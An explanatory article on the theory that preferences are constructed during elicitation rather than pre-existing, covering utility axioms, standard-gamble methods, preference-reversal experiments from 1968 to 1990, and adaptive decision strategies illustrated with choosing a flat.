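# Constructed preferences and the assumption of a hidden true utility function

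## The idea that preferences exist before anyone asks

In economics and psychology, a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea over coffee or surgery over radiation. Most economic theory assumes that people already have such rankings and that their choices and answers reveal them. Many methods for advising people on hard decisions rest on the same assumption. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often form a preference while someone is asking for it. The dispute matters whenever one party tries to act on what another wants. An adviser who thinks preferences already exist will try to measure them, but one who thinks her questions help form them is also responsible for how she asks.

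In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of people's values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with some bias. The second calls the pitches as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third insists that the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to people constructing their values as they answer. Tversky and Thaler thought this third view best fitted the research they were reviewing on preference reversals, in which people choose one option and then put a higher price on the other. Slovic later used the joke as the epigraph to *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

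The three views can each apply to different options. Slovic applied the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who has drunk both coffee and tea for thirty years can presumably say which she likes better without having to construct a preference.

### Orders, numbers and ways of asking

A preference order is a ranking of options from best to worst. It is complete if, for any x and y, the person prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent between them. Indifference means judging the two equally good, so a person who has no view about x and y has an incomplete order. An order is transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, which rules out cycles.

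A utility function assigns numbers to options in a way that reproduces a person's preference order: u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y, and the two numbers are equal exactly when she is indifferent. For a finite list of options anyone can build one by counting. Give each option the number of options on the list, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, tea gets 3, coffee 2 and milk 1. Completeness ensures that every comparison has an answer. Transitivity ensures that a better option counts everything a worse one counts, plus at least one more. The numbers 300, 17 and 4 would serve equally well, because only their order matters. If she also preferred milk to tea, no numbers would serve, since u(tea) would have to be greater than itself. (For infinitely many options the construction needs a further condition, continuity,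 which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking.)

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference, such as asking her to choose, name a price or give a rating. Theories of rational choice assume that her preference order does not depend on incidental features of that procedure. Slovic divides this assumption into description invariance and procedure invariance. Description invariance means that she expresses the same preference when the same options are accurately described in different ways. Procedure invariance means that she expresses the same preference order under equivalent methods of elicitation.

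Under both description invariance and procedure invariance, preferences should behave like physical quantities such as height and weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compared a change of description to a change of viewpoint in the mountains. A traveller who finds that one peak looks taller from the valley and the other looks taller from the pass concludes that one of her impressions is wrong, because the heights have not changed. Slovic compares procedure invariance to weighing. We can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and the two methods agree. Choosing between options is like using the pan balance, and pricing them one at a time is like using the sliding scale. Experiments can test whether preferences are as consistent across methods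 as weights are.

### From shopping baskets to decision analysis

Jeremy Bentham and James Mill, whose ideas lie behind the first formal theories of choice, assumed that people maximise a quantity of satisfaction. In the 1930s and 1940s, as Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002), economists rebuilt their analysis on preferences alone and seemed to have got rid of utility for good. As part of that effort, Paul Samuelson proposed in a 1938 paper to base the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she ranks A above B, and she contradicts herself if at other prices she buys B when she could still afford A. Economists later called this revealed preference. Samuelson wanted to keep psychology out of the theory, but the term brought some of it back by implying that the shopper's ranking existed before her purchase.

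Numerical utility soon returned through the study of choices between gambles. A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one to another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty can show this, and according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In their example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a coin toss that gives her either tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, then u(coffee) is greater than ½u(tea) + ½u(milk). This rearranges to u(coffee) − u(milk) > u(tea) − u(coffee), which means the difference in utility between coffee and milk is greater for her than the difference between tea and coffee.

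Von Neumann and Morgenstern turned this into a theorem about gambles with known odds. Textbooks now list four axioms. The person's preferences among gambles are complete and transitive. They are continuous: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good to her as B. And they are independent: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is C in both cases. Anyone who satisfies all four has a utility function u such that she prefers gamble p to gamble q exactly when

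Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two gambles give to outcome x. Each sum is the gamble's expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which, as Farquhar explains in *Utility Assessment Methods* (1982), an analyst may set wherever is convenient, much as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Most decisions come without stated probabilities. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first edition 1954), started instead from a person's preferences among acts, where an act fixes a consequence for every possible state of the world. If her preferences meet his postulates, she chooses as though she had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and an observer can work out both from her choices. Savage offered the postulates as standards of rationality, so many readers held that experiments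 in which people broke them did not count against them. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, disagreed, concluding that Savage's case for the standards relied on assumptions that experiments had refuted.

Decision analysis, the practice of helping people decide by explicitly modelling their options, beliefs and values, applied these ideas to advising clients. Its standard manual, Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, came out in 1976. According to the publisher's summary of the 1993 reissue, a confused decision maker can "systematically probe his true feelings" about how to trade one objective against another. This wording implies that he has definite preferences despite his confusion. The routine Farquhar describes fits this view. An analyst prepares the client, establishes general features of her preferences (whether more is always better, whether she dislikes risk),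 has her compare gambles, fits a curve to her answers and checks them for consistency. If inconsistencies remain, one remedy is a statistical model that treats them as random error.

Economists held much the same view. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) wrote in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* that economics differs from other social sciences in the belief that "stable, well-defined preferences" and rational choice explain most behaviour.

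### What follows from the axioms

Under these theorems, if a person's choices obey the axioms, a utility function represents those choices. The proofs don't show that she consults the function, or that anything resembling it exists in her head.

A shopper who always takes the cheapest jar of jam on the shelf makes complete and transitive choices, and the function "minus the price" reproduces them exactly, yet she may never have formed an opinion about jam. Someone who makes up her mind afresh each time but always attends to the same considerations would also satisfy the axioms. An observer who saw only her choices could not tell her from a person recalling a stored list of preferences.

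In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli assumed that people get utility from outcomes and used it to explain their attitude to gambles. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* describes the later theory as working in the opposite direction, starting with preferences over lotteries and deducing the utilities of outcomes from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined numerical utility as whatever makes the calculation of expected values legitimate. Their theory assumed a hidden ranking of alternatives, but they conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always say which of two she prefers. They called this a question of fact and recommended further study.

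Violations of the axioms don't settle whether preferences existed beforehand either. When someone's answers form a cycle, no utility function reproduces them. She might have no settled ranking, or she might have one and have made a mistake in reporting it, as the body-temperature view allows. To tell which, an investigator has to ask in more than one way and compare the results.

### One gamble, two questions

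The usual tool for such a comparison is the standard gamble, in which a person weighs a sure outcome against a risky one. Take sums between $0 and $100. The zero and unit of the scale are free, so set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Now offer a woman a sure $40, or a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and adjust p until she finds the two equally good. Suppose she settles on p = 0.6. Equal preference means equal expected utility, so

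u($40) = 0.6 × u($100) + 0.4 × u($0) = 0.6.

Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $40 and a gamble with a 0.6 probability of winning $100 and otherwise nothing. Her utility for $40 is then 0.6, on a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1. Economists call her risk-averse because she values the gamble at only $40, although it pays $60 on average. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the scale of these numbers is meaningful only in connection with the probabilities in lotteries, so the 0.6 does not mean that $40 would give her six-tenths of the pleasure of $100.

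An analyst can use a few such answers to evaluate many other options. Abbas, in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (2010), explains that under the axioms any option, however many outcomes it has, reduces to an equally good gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Suppose a venture offers a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $40 and a 20% chance of nothing. Replacing the $40 with the gamble she called its equal, a 60% chance of $100, turns the venture into a chance of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68 of winning $100. She should prefer it to a sure $40, which is worth a chance of 0.6. The analyst can therefore advise her on a venture she has never considered, but the advice is sound only if the 0.6 describes her preferences and not just her answer to that one question.

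The analyst can check by reversing the question. He fixes the gamble at a 0.6 chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and asks her to name the sure sum that is just as good. That sum is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If procedure invariance holds and she prefers more money to less, she has to say $40, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 and $40 is the only sum with that utility.

Suppose she says $50. The first answer implies u($40) = 0.6 and the second implies u($50) = 0.6, which cannot both hold if she prefers $50 to $40. Changing the zero or unit of the utility scale does not help, because the two utilities would still be equal. If someone offers her $45 in place of the gamble, an analyst relying on the first answer will tell her to accept, while one relying on the second will tell her to refuse.

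Two questions about a person's preferences count as equivalent only if her starting position is the same in both. Farquhar distinguishes selling a gamble one owns from buying one, receiving one as a gift or giving one up. People can legitimately name different sums in these cases, since someone who owns a gamble is already richer than someone who doesn't. A gap between a buying price and a selling price is therefore weaker evidence against invariance than a gap between two answers given from the same position.

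In practice the match is often poor. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, whose experiments Farquhar summarises, found that people generally appear more willing to take risks when they name certainty equivalents than when they name matching probabilities. The $50 answer differs in the same direction. The gap may depend on the subject matter. In *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes*, Klimack, Kloeber and colleagues (2015) studied a decision with several objectives and no money at stake, and got similar results from both methods, unlike earlier work on economic decisions. An analyst who uses only one method can't see whether there is a gap, so Farquhar recommends using more than one.

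### Four parts of the hidden-utility premise

Approaches from revealed preference to decision analysis share the hidden-utility premise, which is the belief that a person has a true utility function before anyone asks and that observation can recover it. This premise combines four claims, which can fail separately.

| Part | Claim | In the $40 example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The ranking is there beforehand. | Before she hears of the gamble, some chance of $100 is already as good to her as a sure $40. |
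| Stability | Asking does not change the ranking. | That chance is the same after the interview as before it. |
| Invariance | Equivalent questions reveal the same ranking. | A matching probability of 0.6 for $40 goes with a certainty equivalent of $40 for the 0.6 gamble. |
| Access | Behaviour reveals the ranking apart from errors of known form. | If her answers scatter around 0.6, an analyst who knows the pattern of the scatter can recover 0.6. |

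Invariance is the easiest to test because it concerns only the answers. Its failure does not refute existence, just as a person still has a weight when two bathroom scales disagree. But she can't learn her weight from them without knowing which scale is off and by how much, and conflicting answers raise the same problem for access. If a client has said both $40 and $50, an analyst who still believes in a hidden ranking has to explain the error, and "people make mistakes" is too vague to identify the right number.

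Consistent answers do not prove that a preference existed before the questions. A client who had never thought about gambles might form an attitude during the first question and apply it to every later one. Her answers would agree with one another and support sound predictions about what she will do next week, but they would be poor evidence of what she wanted before the interview. A different first question might have led her to a different attitude. Even when a preference does exist beforehand, asking about it can change it, just as a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea.

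AI researchers later adopted a similar model, in which a person has a reward function that assigns a number to each state or action to represent how good it is. A machine must infer this function from the person's behaviour or feedback. The researchers' proposals rely on the four claims to different degrees.

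## Experiments in which the way of asking reversed the answer, 1968–1990

In the late 1960s Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, studied how people evaluate simple gambles, such as a 0.3 chance of winning $16 with a 0.7 chance of losing $4. Their 1968 results depended on the kind of answer they asked for. People relied mainly on the probabilities when they rated how attractive a gamble was or chose between two gambles, but mainly on the sums of money when they named the most they would pay to play or the least they would accept for a ticket to play. Their prices depended mainly on the amount to win if they liked the gamble, and on the amount to lose if they disliked it.

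The two psychologists traced this to how people arrive at a price. Someone pricing an attractive gamble starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and lowers it to allow for everything else. Turning a probability into dollars is hard, so the adjustment is crude. Some people subtract a constant. Others multiply the prize by the chance of winning it and forget about the possible loss. A choice between two gambles has no such starting number, and people can compare odds with odds and prize with prize.

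### A pair of bets built to produce a contradiction

The 1968 findings concerned what influenced answers across many gambles, and they didn't yet show anyone contradicting herself. But if probabilities drive choices and payoffs drive prices, a suitable pair of gambles should make people choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to build such pairs. One of them was:

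- a "P bet", with a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1;
- a "$ bet", with a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2.

The P bet pays almost the same on average as the $ bet ($3.95 versus $3.94), but it has much better odds and a much smaller prize.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the two bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They did not play any of the bets for money. They chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) then priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare.

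The students' own ratings suggest that they were not picking between the bets at random. They had marked the strength of each preference on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and the average was 2.94. Students who chose the P bet and later contradicted themselves had felt about as strongly about it (3.10) as those who stayed consistent (3.06).

The second experiment asked for buying prices, and reversals became less common. This runs against expected utility theory, which allows some reversals with buying prices, because a buyer starts out poorer than an owner, but none with selling prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had expected the drop on psychological grounds. Sellers ask for more than buyers offer, and they can exaggerate more with the $ bet because its prize is larger. Few people would ask for much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4. In the first experiment, selling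 prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth, while buying prices in the second averaged slightly below.

The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to examine what students attended to when choosing and when pricing. They chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time otherwise, but the size of the losses made no difference to their prices. The larger the prize in the $ bet relative to the P bet, the more students priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the correlation between relative prize size and their choices was close to zero.

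In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran 14 students individually, with long instructions and real payouts. Each student went through the choices and the prices three times, with reminders of earlier answers before the last round, and only the last round counted. To get honest prices, the experimenters used Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's 1964 method. The student named a selling price, and a roulette wheel then determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the full offer, and otherwise he played it. A student who valued a bet at 10 points did best by naming 10, because if he asked for 12 he might miss an offer of 11, and if he asked for 8 he might have to sell for 9. Even so, six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen a P bet, and five more did so sometimes.

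### Could careless answers explain it?

Random slips would produce some reversals even in people with settled preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore worked out what slips alone could do. Suppose that a person truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and that this is the same whether she is choosing or pricing. In choosing, she reports the opposite of her true preference with probability r, and in pricing with probability s. There are two ways for her to choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher. She may prefer the P bet and slip when pricing, or prefer the $ bet and slip when choosing. The probability of one or the other is

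p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The other three combinations of answers have similar formulas. Call the observed proportions a (P bet favoured both times), b (P bet chosen, $ bet priced higher), c ($ bet chosen, P bet priced higher) and d ($ bet favoured both times). The slip rates then cancel out, which leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, so the right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is ½. The other two experiments also gave impossible values, so slips of this kind could not have produced the answers. The calculation assumes that a slip is equally likely whichever bet the person prefers, so it doesn't rule out a one-sided error, such as a tendency to overprice the $ bet.

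Interviews after the third experiment suggested why the answers reversed. One student, L. H., defended a high price for a $ bet by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he replied that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the relative size of the payoffs when pricing. Another said that his view of the $ bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". A third admitted using two different models, said both were sound enough for betting, and declined to change his answers.

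### The money pump

The interviewers also tried to talk the students out of their reversals. If pointing out the inconsistency didn't work, they described a way of exploiting it, which economists and philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a player would rather have the P bet than the $ bet, but values the $ bet at 15 chips and the P bet at 9. An experimenter who owns both bets can proceed as follows:

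1. He sells her the $ bet for 15 chips.
2. He offers to swap it for the P bet, which she accepts because she prefers the P bet.
3. He buys the P bet back for 9 chips.

He has both bets again, she has lost 6 chips, and no one has played either bet. If her preferences stay the same, he can repeat the cycle until she runs out of chips.

Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. The pump works only on someone who will buy at the price she named as a seller and keep trading after noticing the first loss. Most people would presumably stop, which limits what the pump shows about the harm reversals do in ordinary life. Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call the behaviour irrational, since rough methods of pricing save effort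 and the world is not usually designed to exploit them.

The revised answers are weak evidence of what the students had wanted all along. A student can remove a reversal by changing either his choice or his prices. The interview may have helped him report a settled preference he already had, or it may have led him to adopt one while an experimenter pressed him to be consistent.

### The Four Queens casino

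Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas to test whether reversals would also occur outside the laboratory. They published the results in a journal the next year. A professional dealer ran the game with a computer and a roulette wheel, and a full game took one to four hours. In ten weeks, 44 people completed 53 games. The players included seven Las Vegas dealers, a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

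Players bought 250 chips with their own money and decided beforehand what a chip would be worth. Of the 53 games, 32 used 5-cent chips, 18 used 10-cent chips and three used 25-cent chips. (Slovic's later summary gives the value of a chip as 25 cents.) The largest win was $83.50 and the largest loss was $82.75.

One pair consisted of these two bets:

- P bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
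- $ bet: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The P bet gave players an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Yet players put the higher price on the $ bet about 88% of the time, and almost as often (87%) when they had chosen the P bet.

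The table compares the casino results for all favourable pairs with the three earlier experiments. The 1971 percentages follow from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic published.

| Experiment | Participants and prices | P bet chosen, then $ bet priced higher | $ bet chosen, then P bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
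| 1971, third | 14 students, real selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas | 44 casino players, real selling prices | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, made by exchanging the wins and losses of the favourable ones, to test two less interesting explanations of the high prices. Players might have been asking too much out of a bargaining habit, or they might have wanted to keep the bets because playing is more fun than selling. Either motive would make people value unfavourable bets too highly as well. If people instead start from the most prominent sum and adjust too little, they should pay too much to get rid of an unfavourable $ bet, because its large possible loss is their starting point. As this predicts, when players chose the $ bet from an unfavourable pair, they later put the better price on the P bet 76% of the time, against 20% for reversals the other way.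 This result rests on fewer answers because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

### Economists try to get rid of the effect

Most economists first learned of preference reversals from two fellow economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, who saw that reversals threatened more than the transitivity axiom. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even the simplest choices. But they did not take the data at face value, and they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

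They had reason to expect success. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, any of which might have made the reversals irrelevant to economics. People have little reason to think hard about imaginary bets. Someone forced to choose between two bets she likes equally may look inconsistent when she is not. A player who wins early is richer by the time she prices the later bets, and sellers may ask for more than a thing is worth to them out of bargaining habit. The order of the tasks might affect the answers, and participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

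Grether and Plott designed their experiments to test other possible explanations for the reversals. They compared participants who had monetary incentives with others who did not, controlled for changes in wealth and for order, let people say they were indifferent, and tested for bargaining habits. The experimenters were now economists. The reversals remained. Even without incentives, people who chose a P bet priced the $ bet higher more than half the time, and they did so more often when money was at stake.

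Other economists tried stronger measures against preference reversals. Slovic describes how Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in a pair worth more on average than the other, and how Reilly (1982) put the money on the desk in front of each participant. Reilly reduced the rate of reversals somewhat, but a substantial number persisted in both studies. Market experiments in the 1990s finally eliminated them with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

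The economists had ruled out sloppy experiments as the sole cause of the effect, but had not identified which assumption of the theory it violated.

### Intransitive preferences or inconsistent questions?

A person who chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher could be violating either transitivity or procedure invariance. If procedure invariance holds, she is indifferent between each bet and the price she gives it. She then values the P bet's price as much as the P bet, prefers the P bet to the $ bet, and values the $ bet as much as its price. But the $ bet's price is more money than the P bet's price, so her preferences form a cycle. If her preferences are transitive, at least one of her prices must disagree with her choices.

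Theorists had pursued the first possibility. Loomes and Sugden developed regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what they would have got from the rejected option, so their preferences can form cycles without any mistake. Others, including Holt and the pair Karni and Safra, kept transitivity but dropped the independence axiom. The roulette-wheel offer makes naming a price a gamble, and someone whose preferences violate independence may do better by naming a price other than what the bet is worth to her. That argument does not easily explain the first experiment of 1971, in which reversals were very common although no wheel was involved.

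In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman told the possibilities apart by adding a sure sum of money to the choices. By Slovic's account, each participant chose between the two bets, chose between each bet and the sure sum, and priced both bets. The analysis concentrated on reversals in which the sure sum lay between the two prices.

A woman might choose the P bet over the $ bet but price the P bet at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14. If the sure sum is 10 chips, her choices between that sum and each bet can come out in four ways.

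| 10 chips or the P bet? | 10 chips or the $ bet? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | $ bet | Her choices are intransitive: P bet over $ bet, $ bet over 10 chips, 10 chips over P bet. |
| 10 chips | 10 chips | She overpriced the $ bet: she said 14 but gives it up for 10. |
| P bet | $ bet | She underpriced the P bet: she said 8 but refuses 10 for it. |
| P bet | 10 chips | She overpriced the $ bet and underpriced the P bet. |

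Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% came from prices that were inconsistent with choices, and overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Regret theory could therefore explain at most a small part of the effect.

"Overpricing" here means only that a person's price for a bet is too high relative to her choices. One could equally say that she undervalues the $ bet when choosing, so it doesn't follow that her choices show what she really wants and her prices are mistaken.

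### Why prices and choices pull apart

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed most of the overpricing to scale compatibility, which means that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so payoffs get extra weight in pricing. This might happen because converting a feature from other units takes effort and invites error, or because being asked for a dollar amount directs attention to the payoffs. A computer study by Schkade and Johnson supports the second explanation. They recorded how long people looked at each piece of information. People whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those whose preferences did not reverse showed little difference.

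If matching units are the cause, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with six pairs of bets, three for money and three for prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to all the town's cinemas. Reversals fell from 41% with money to 24% with the other prizes. This large drop fits the explanation but still leaves many reversals unexplained.

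Compatibility should also matter when there is no risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people to compare delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but when they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept for each, they priced the later payment higher 75% of the time. More than half of the responses were reversals. A theory that attributes reversals to unusual attitudes to chance does not explain these, because the options are not gambles.

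A second cause came out of research on matched options. In a 1975 study, Slovic had participants adjust pairs of options, such as baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs or typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they judged the two equally good. When they chose between the matched options in a later session, they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature, although someone who found the two equal would have no reason to favour either.

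In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) generalized this into the prominence effect, the hypothesis that the more important feature counts for more in choosing than in matching. They suggested that choosing encourages people to look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. Matching requires a number, so people have to work out how much of one feature is worth a given amount of the other.

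In their highway safety problem, traffic accidents kill about 600 people a year, and a ministry is considering two programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When participants were asked to choose, 67% preferred X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply a choice between the original programmes. For example, someone who says that X would be as good as Y at $40 million must think X is too expensive at $55 million, and would therefore choose Y. Only 4% of the answers implied a choice of X.

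Each answer also implies a value for a life saved. X saves 70 more people than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life, so a person who chooses X values a life at no less than that. Someone who fills in $40 million as the cost of X is willing to pay an extra $28 million for the same 70 lives, or $400,000 each. A ministry would conclude that most people value a life at more than $614,000 if it asked them to choose, but that almost everyone values it at less if it asked for matching figures.

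Pricing a gamble is also a form of matching, since the person names a sum of money equal in value to the gamble. If the probability of winning is the more important feature, it will count for more in choices between gambles than in prices. Compatibility gives payoffs more weight in pricing, and prominence gives probabilities more weight in choosing, so both contribute to the same reversal. This complicates any attempt to use choices to correct prices, because choosing also affects how features are weighted.

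### Invariance and the rest of the premise

For gambles, delayed payments and trade-offs like the highway problem, these experiments refute the invariance part of the hidden-utility premise. Equivalent questions produced different rankings, and the differences were large, predictable in advance and persisted despite incentives. But the experiments covered a narrow range of tasks. Most of the gambles had nearly equal expected values and were designed to trade better odds against larger payoffs. Nobody showed that people reverse their preference between a large sum and a small one at the same odds.

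The failure of invariance also makes it harder to infer a true utility function from people's answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned in 1971 that anyone inferring utilities from prices or choices should expect the results to vary with the method. By 1990 researchers knew in which direction prices were biased relative to choices, but not which of the two to correct.

The experiments did not properly test whether a ranking stays stable when people are asked about it. That would require measuring the ranking before anyone asked, or at least comparing people who had been asked with people who had not. Nine of the 11 students interviewed in 1971 did change their answers, but under direct pressure from the experimenter.

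The 1990 diagnosis does not settle whether people have an underlying ranking of the options. In nine out of ten reversals, the choices among the two bets and the sure sum were transitive, so a person could have had a ranking all along, followed it when choosing and distorted it when naming a price. She could also have worked out each choice on the spot, giving most weight to the odds every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic had not yet given up the idea of an underlying ranking when they reported their casino experiment. They wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information can lead a person to judgments that "do an injustice to his underlying system of values".

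## The theory that people build preferences when asked, 1980–2006

By 1995 Slovic no longer assumed that people have an underlying system of values, and he was asking in what sense preferences exist at all. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* (2006), trace the shift through the words researchers used. Researchers first called preferences "labile", meaning that they changed with how the question was asked. By the early 1990s researchers were studying situations in which a preference might not exist until a task required one.

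To justify this change, psychologists needed both evidence of contradictory answers and an explanation of how someone without a ranking arrives at an answer. They started from Herbert Simon's 1956 argument that people have limited attention and ability to calculate, so they look for an option that is good enough. Bettman, Luce and Payne applied this idea to shoppers in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998). They argued that because shoppers' processing capacity is limited, they often have no well-defined preferences and construct them with strategies that depend on the task.

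### Four ways to choose a flat

John Payne and James Bettman of Duke University and Eric Johnson of the University of Pennsylvania gave the fullest account of these strategies in a review, *Behavioral Decision Research* (1992), and a book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). They argued that a person knows several ways of deciding and picks one by weighing the effort it takes against its accuracy.

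Suppose a woman is choosing among three flats. She has rated each flat from 0 to 10 on rent, commute and size, with higher scores for lower rent and shorter commutes, and given each attribute a weight.

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Commute | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Size | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

She could decide in at least four ways:

- Weighted adding: she multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. A gets 65, B gets 71 and C gets 57, so she takes B.
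- Lexicographic choice: she looks only at the most important attribute and takes the best flat on it, moving to the next attribute only to break a tie. Rent matters most, so she takes A.
- Elimination by aspects: she goes through the attributes one at a time and drops every flat that falls below a cut-off. If she wants at least a 6, C goes out on rent and A on commute, which leaves B.
- Satisficing: she takes the flats in the order she sees them and accepts the first that is good enough on everything. If a 5 will do and she sees A, then C, she rejects A for its commute, takes C and never visits B.

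Payne and colleagues measured effort by counting elementary mental steps. She already knows the weights, so weighted adding takes nine readings, nine multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, or 26 steps. Lexicographic choice takes three readings and two comparisons. It gives her a flat that scores 6 points lower on the weighted sum, but she may accept that to save 21 steps. With thirty flats on the list, she would probably screen by rent first and calculate weighted sums only for the few that remained. Under time pressure, people tend to switch to simpler strategies.

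The form of a request can push a renter towards one strategy. If a letting agent asks which of two flats she prefers, she can compare the rents and choose flat A. If he asks her to score each flat out of 100, she has to combine the attributes within each flat, and flat B may score higher. If it does, she will have reversed her preference without making a mistake in either task.

So far, though, she has had a utility function. Her weights were 5, 3 and 2 before the agent spoke, and an observer who knew which shortcut she was using could correct for it. Payne, Bettman and Johnson had to go further to get from strategies to constructed preferences. In the earlier chapters of their book, they assumed that a person surveys her strategies, selects one and then applies it. In the constructive version, people make up the procedure as they go and change it in response to what they notice.

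Slovic lists some of the moves. People cancel features that the options share, discard differences that seem too small to matter, bring in a new consideration that favours one option, or redescribe the problem until one option is at least as good as the others in every respect. The woman might lean towards A because of the rent, then think that she could read on the train. If that raises her score for A's commute from 4 to 7, A's weighted sum rises to 74 and it beats B. An analyst who interviewed her the next day would find that her choice fitted her utility function perfectly, but she would have formed that function while choosing.

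Accuracy is also harder to define if people construct their preferences. A shortcut is accurate if it picks what careful weighing would have picked, so judging it requires a set of weights. Researchers can use expected value as an outside standard for gambles, but for flats they have only the woman's own weights. If she settles those while deciding, it is unclear whether taking A was a mistake.

### Recording where people look

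Two strategies can lead to the same choice, as weighted adding and elimination both led to flat B, so choices alone can't show which one a person used. Psychologists therefore turned to process tracing, recording the steps that come before an answer. A program called Mouselab hides each piece of information in a box on a screen, which opens only while the cursor is on it. The computer logs which boxes a person opens, in what order and for how long. Someone adding up weighted ratings should open every box, flat by flat, while someone choosing lexicographically should open only the boxes in the rent row.

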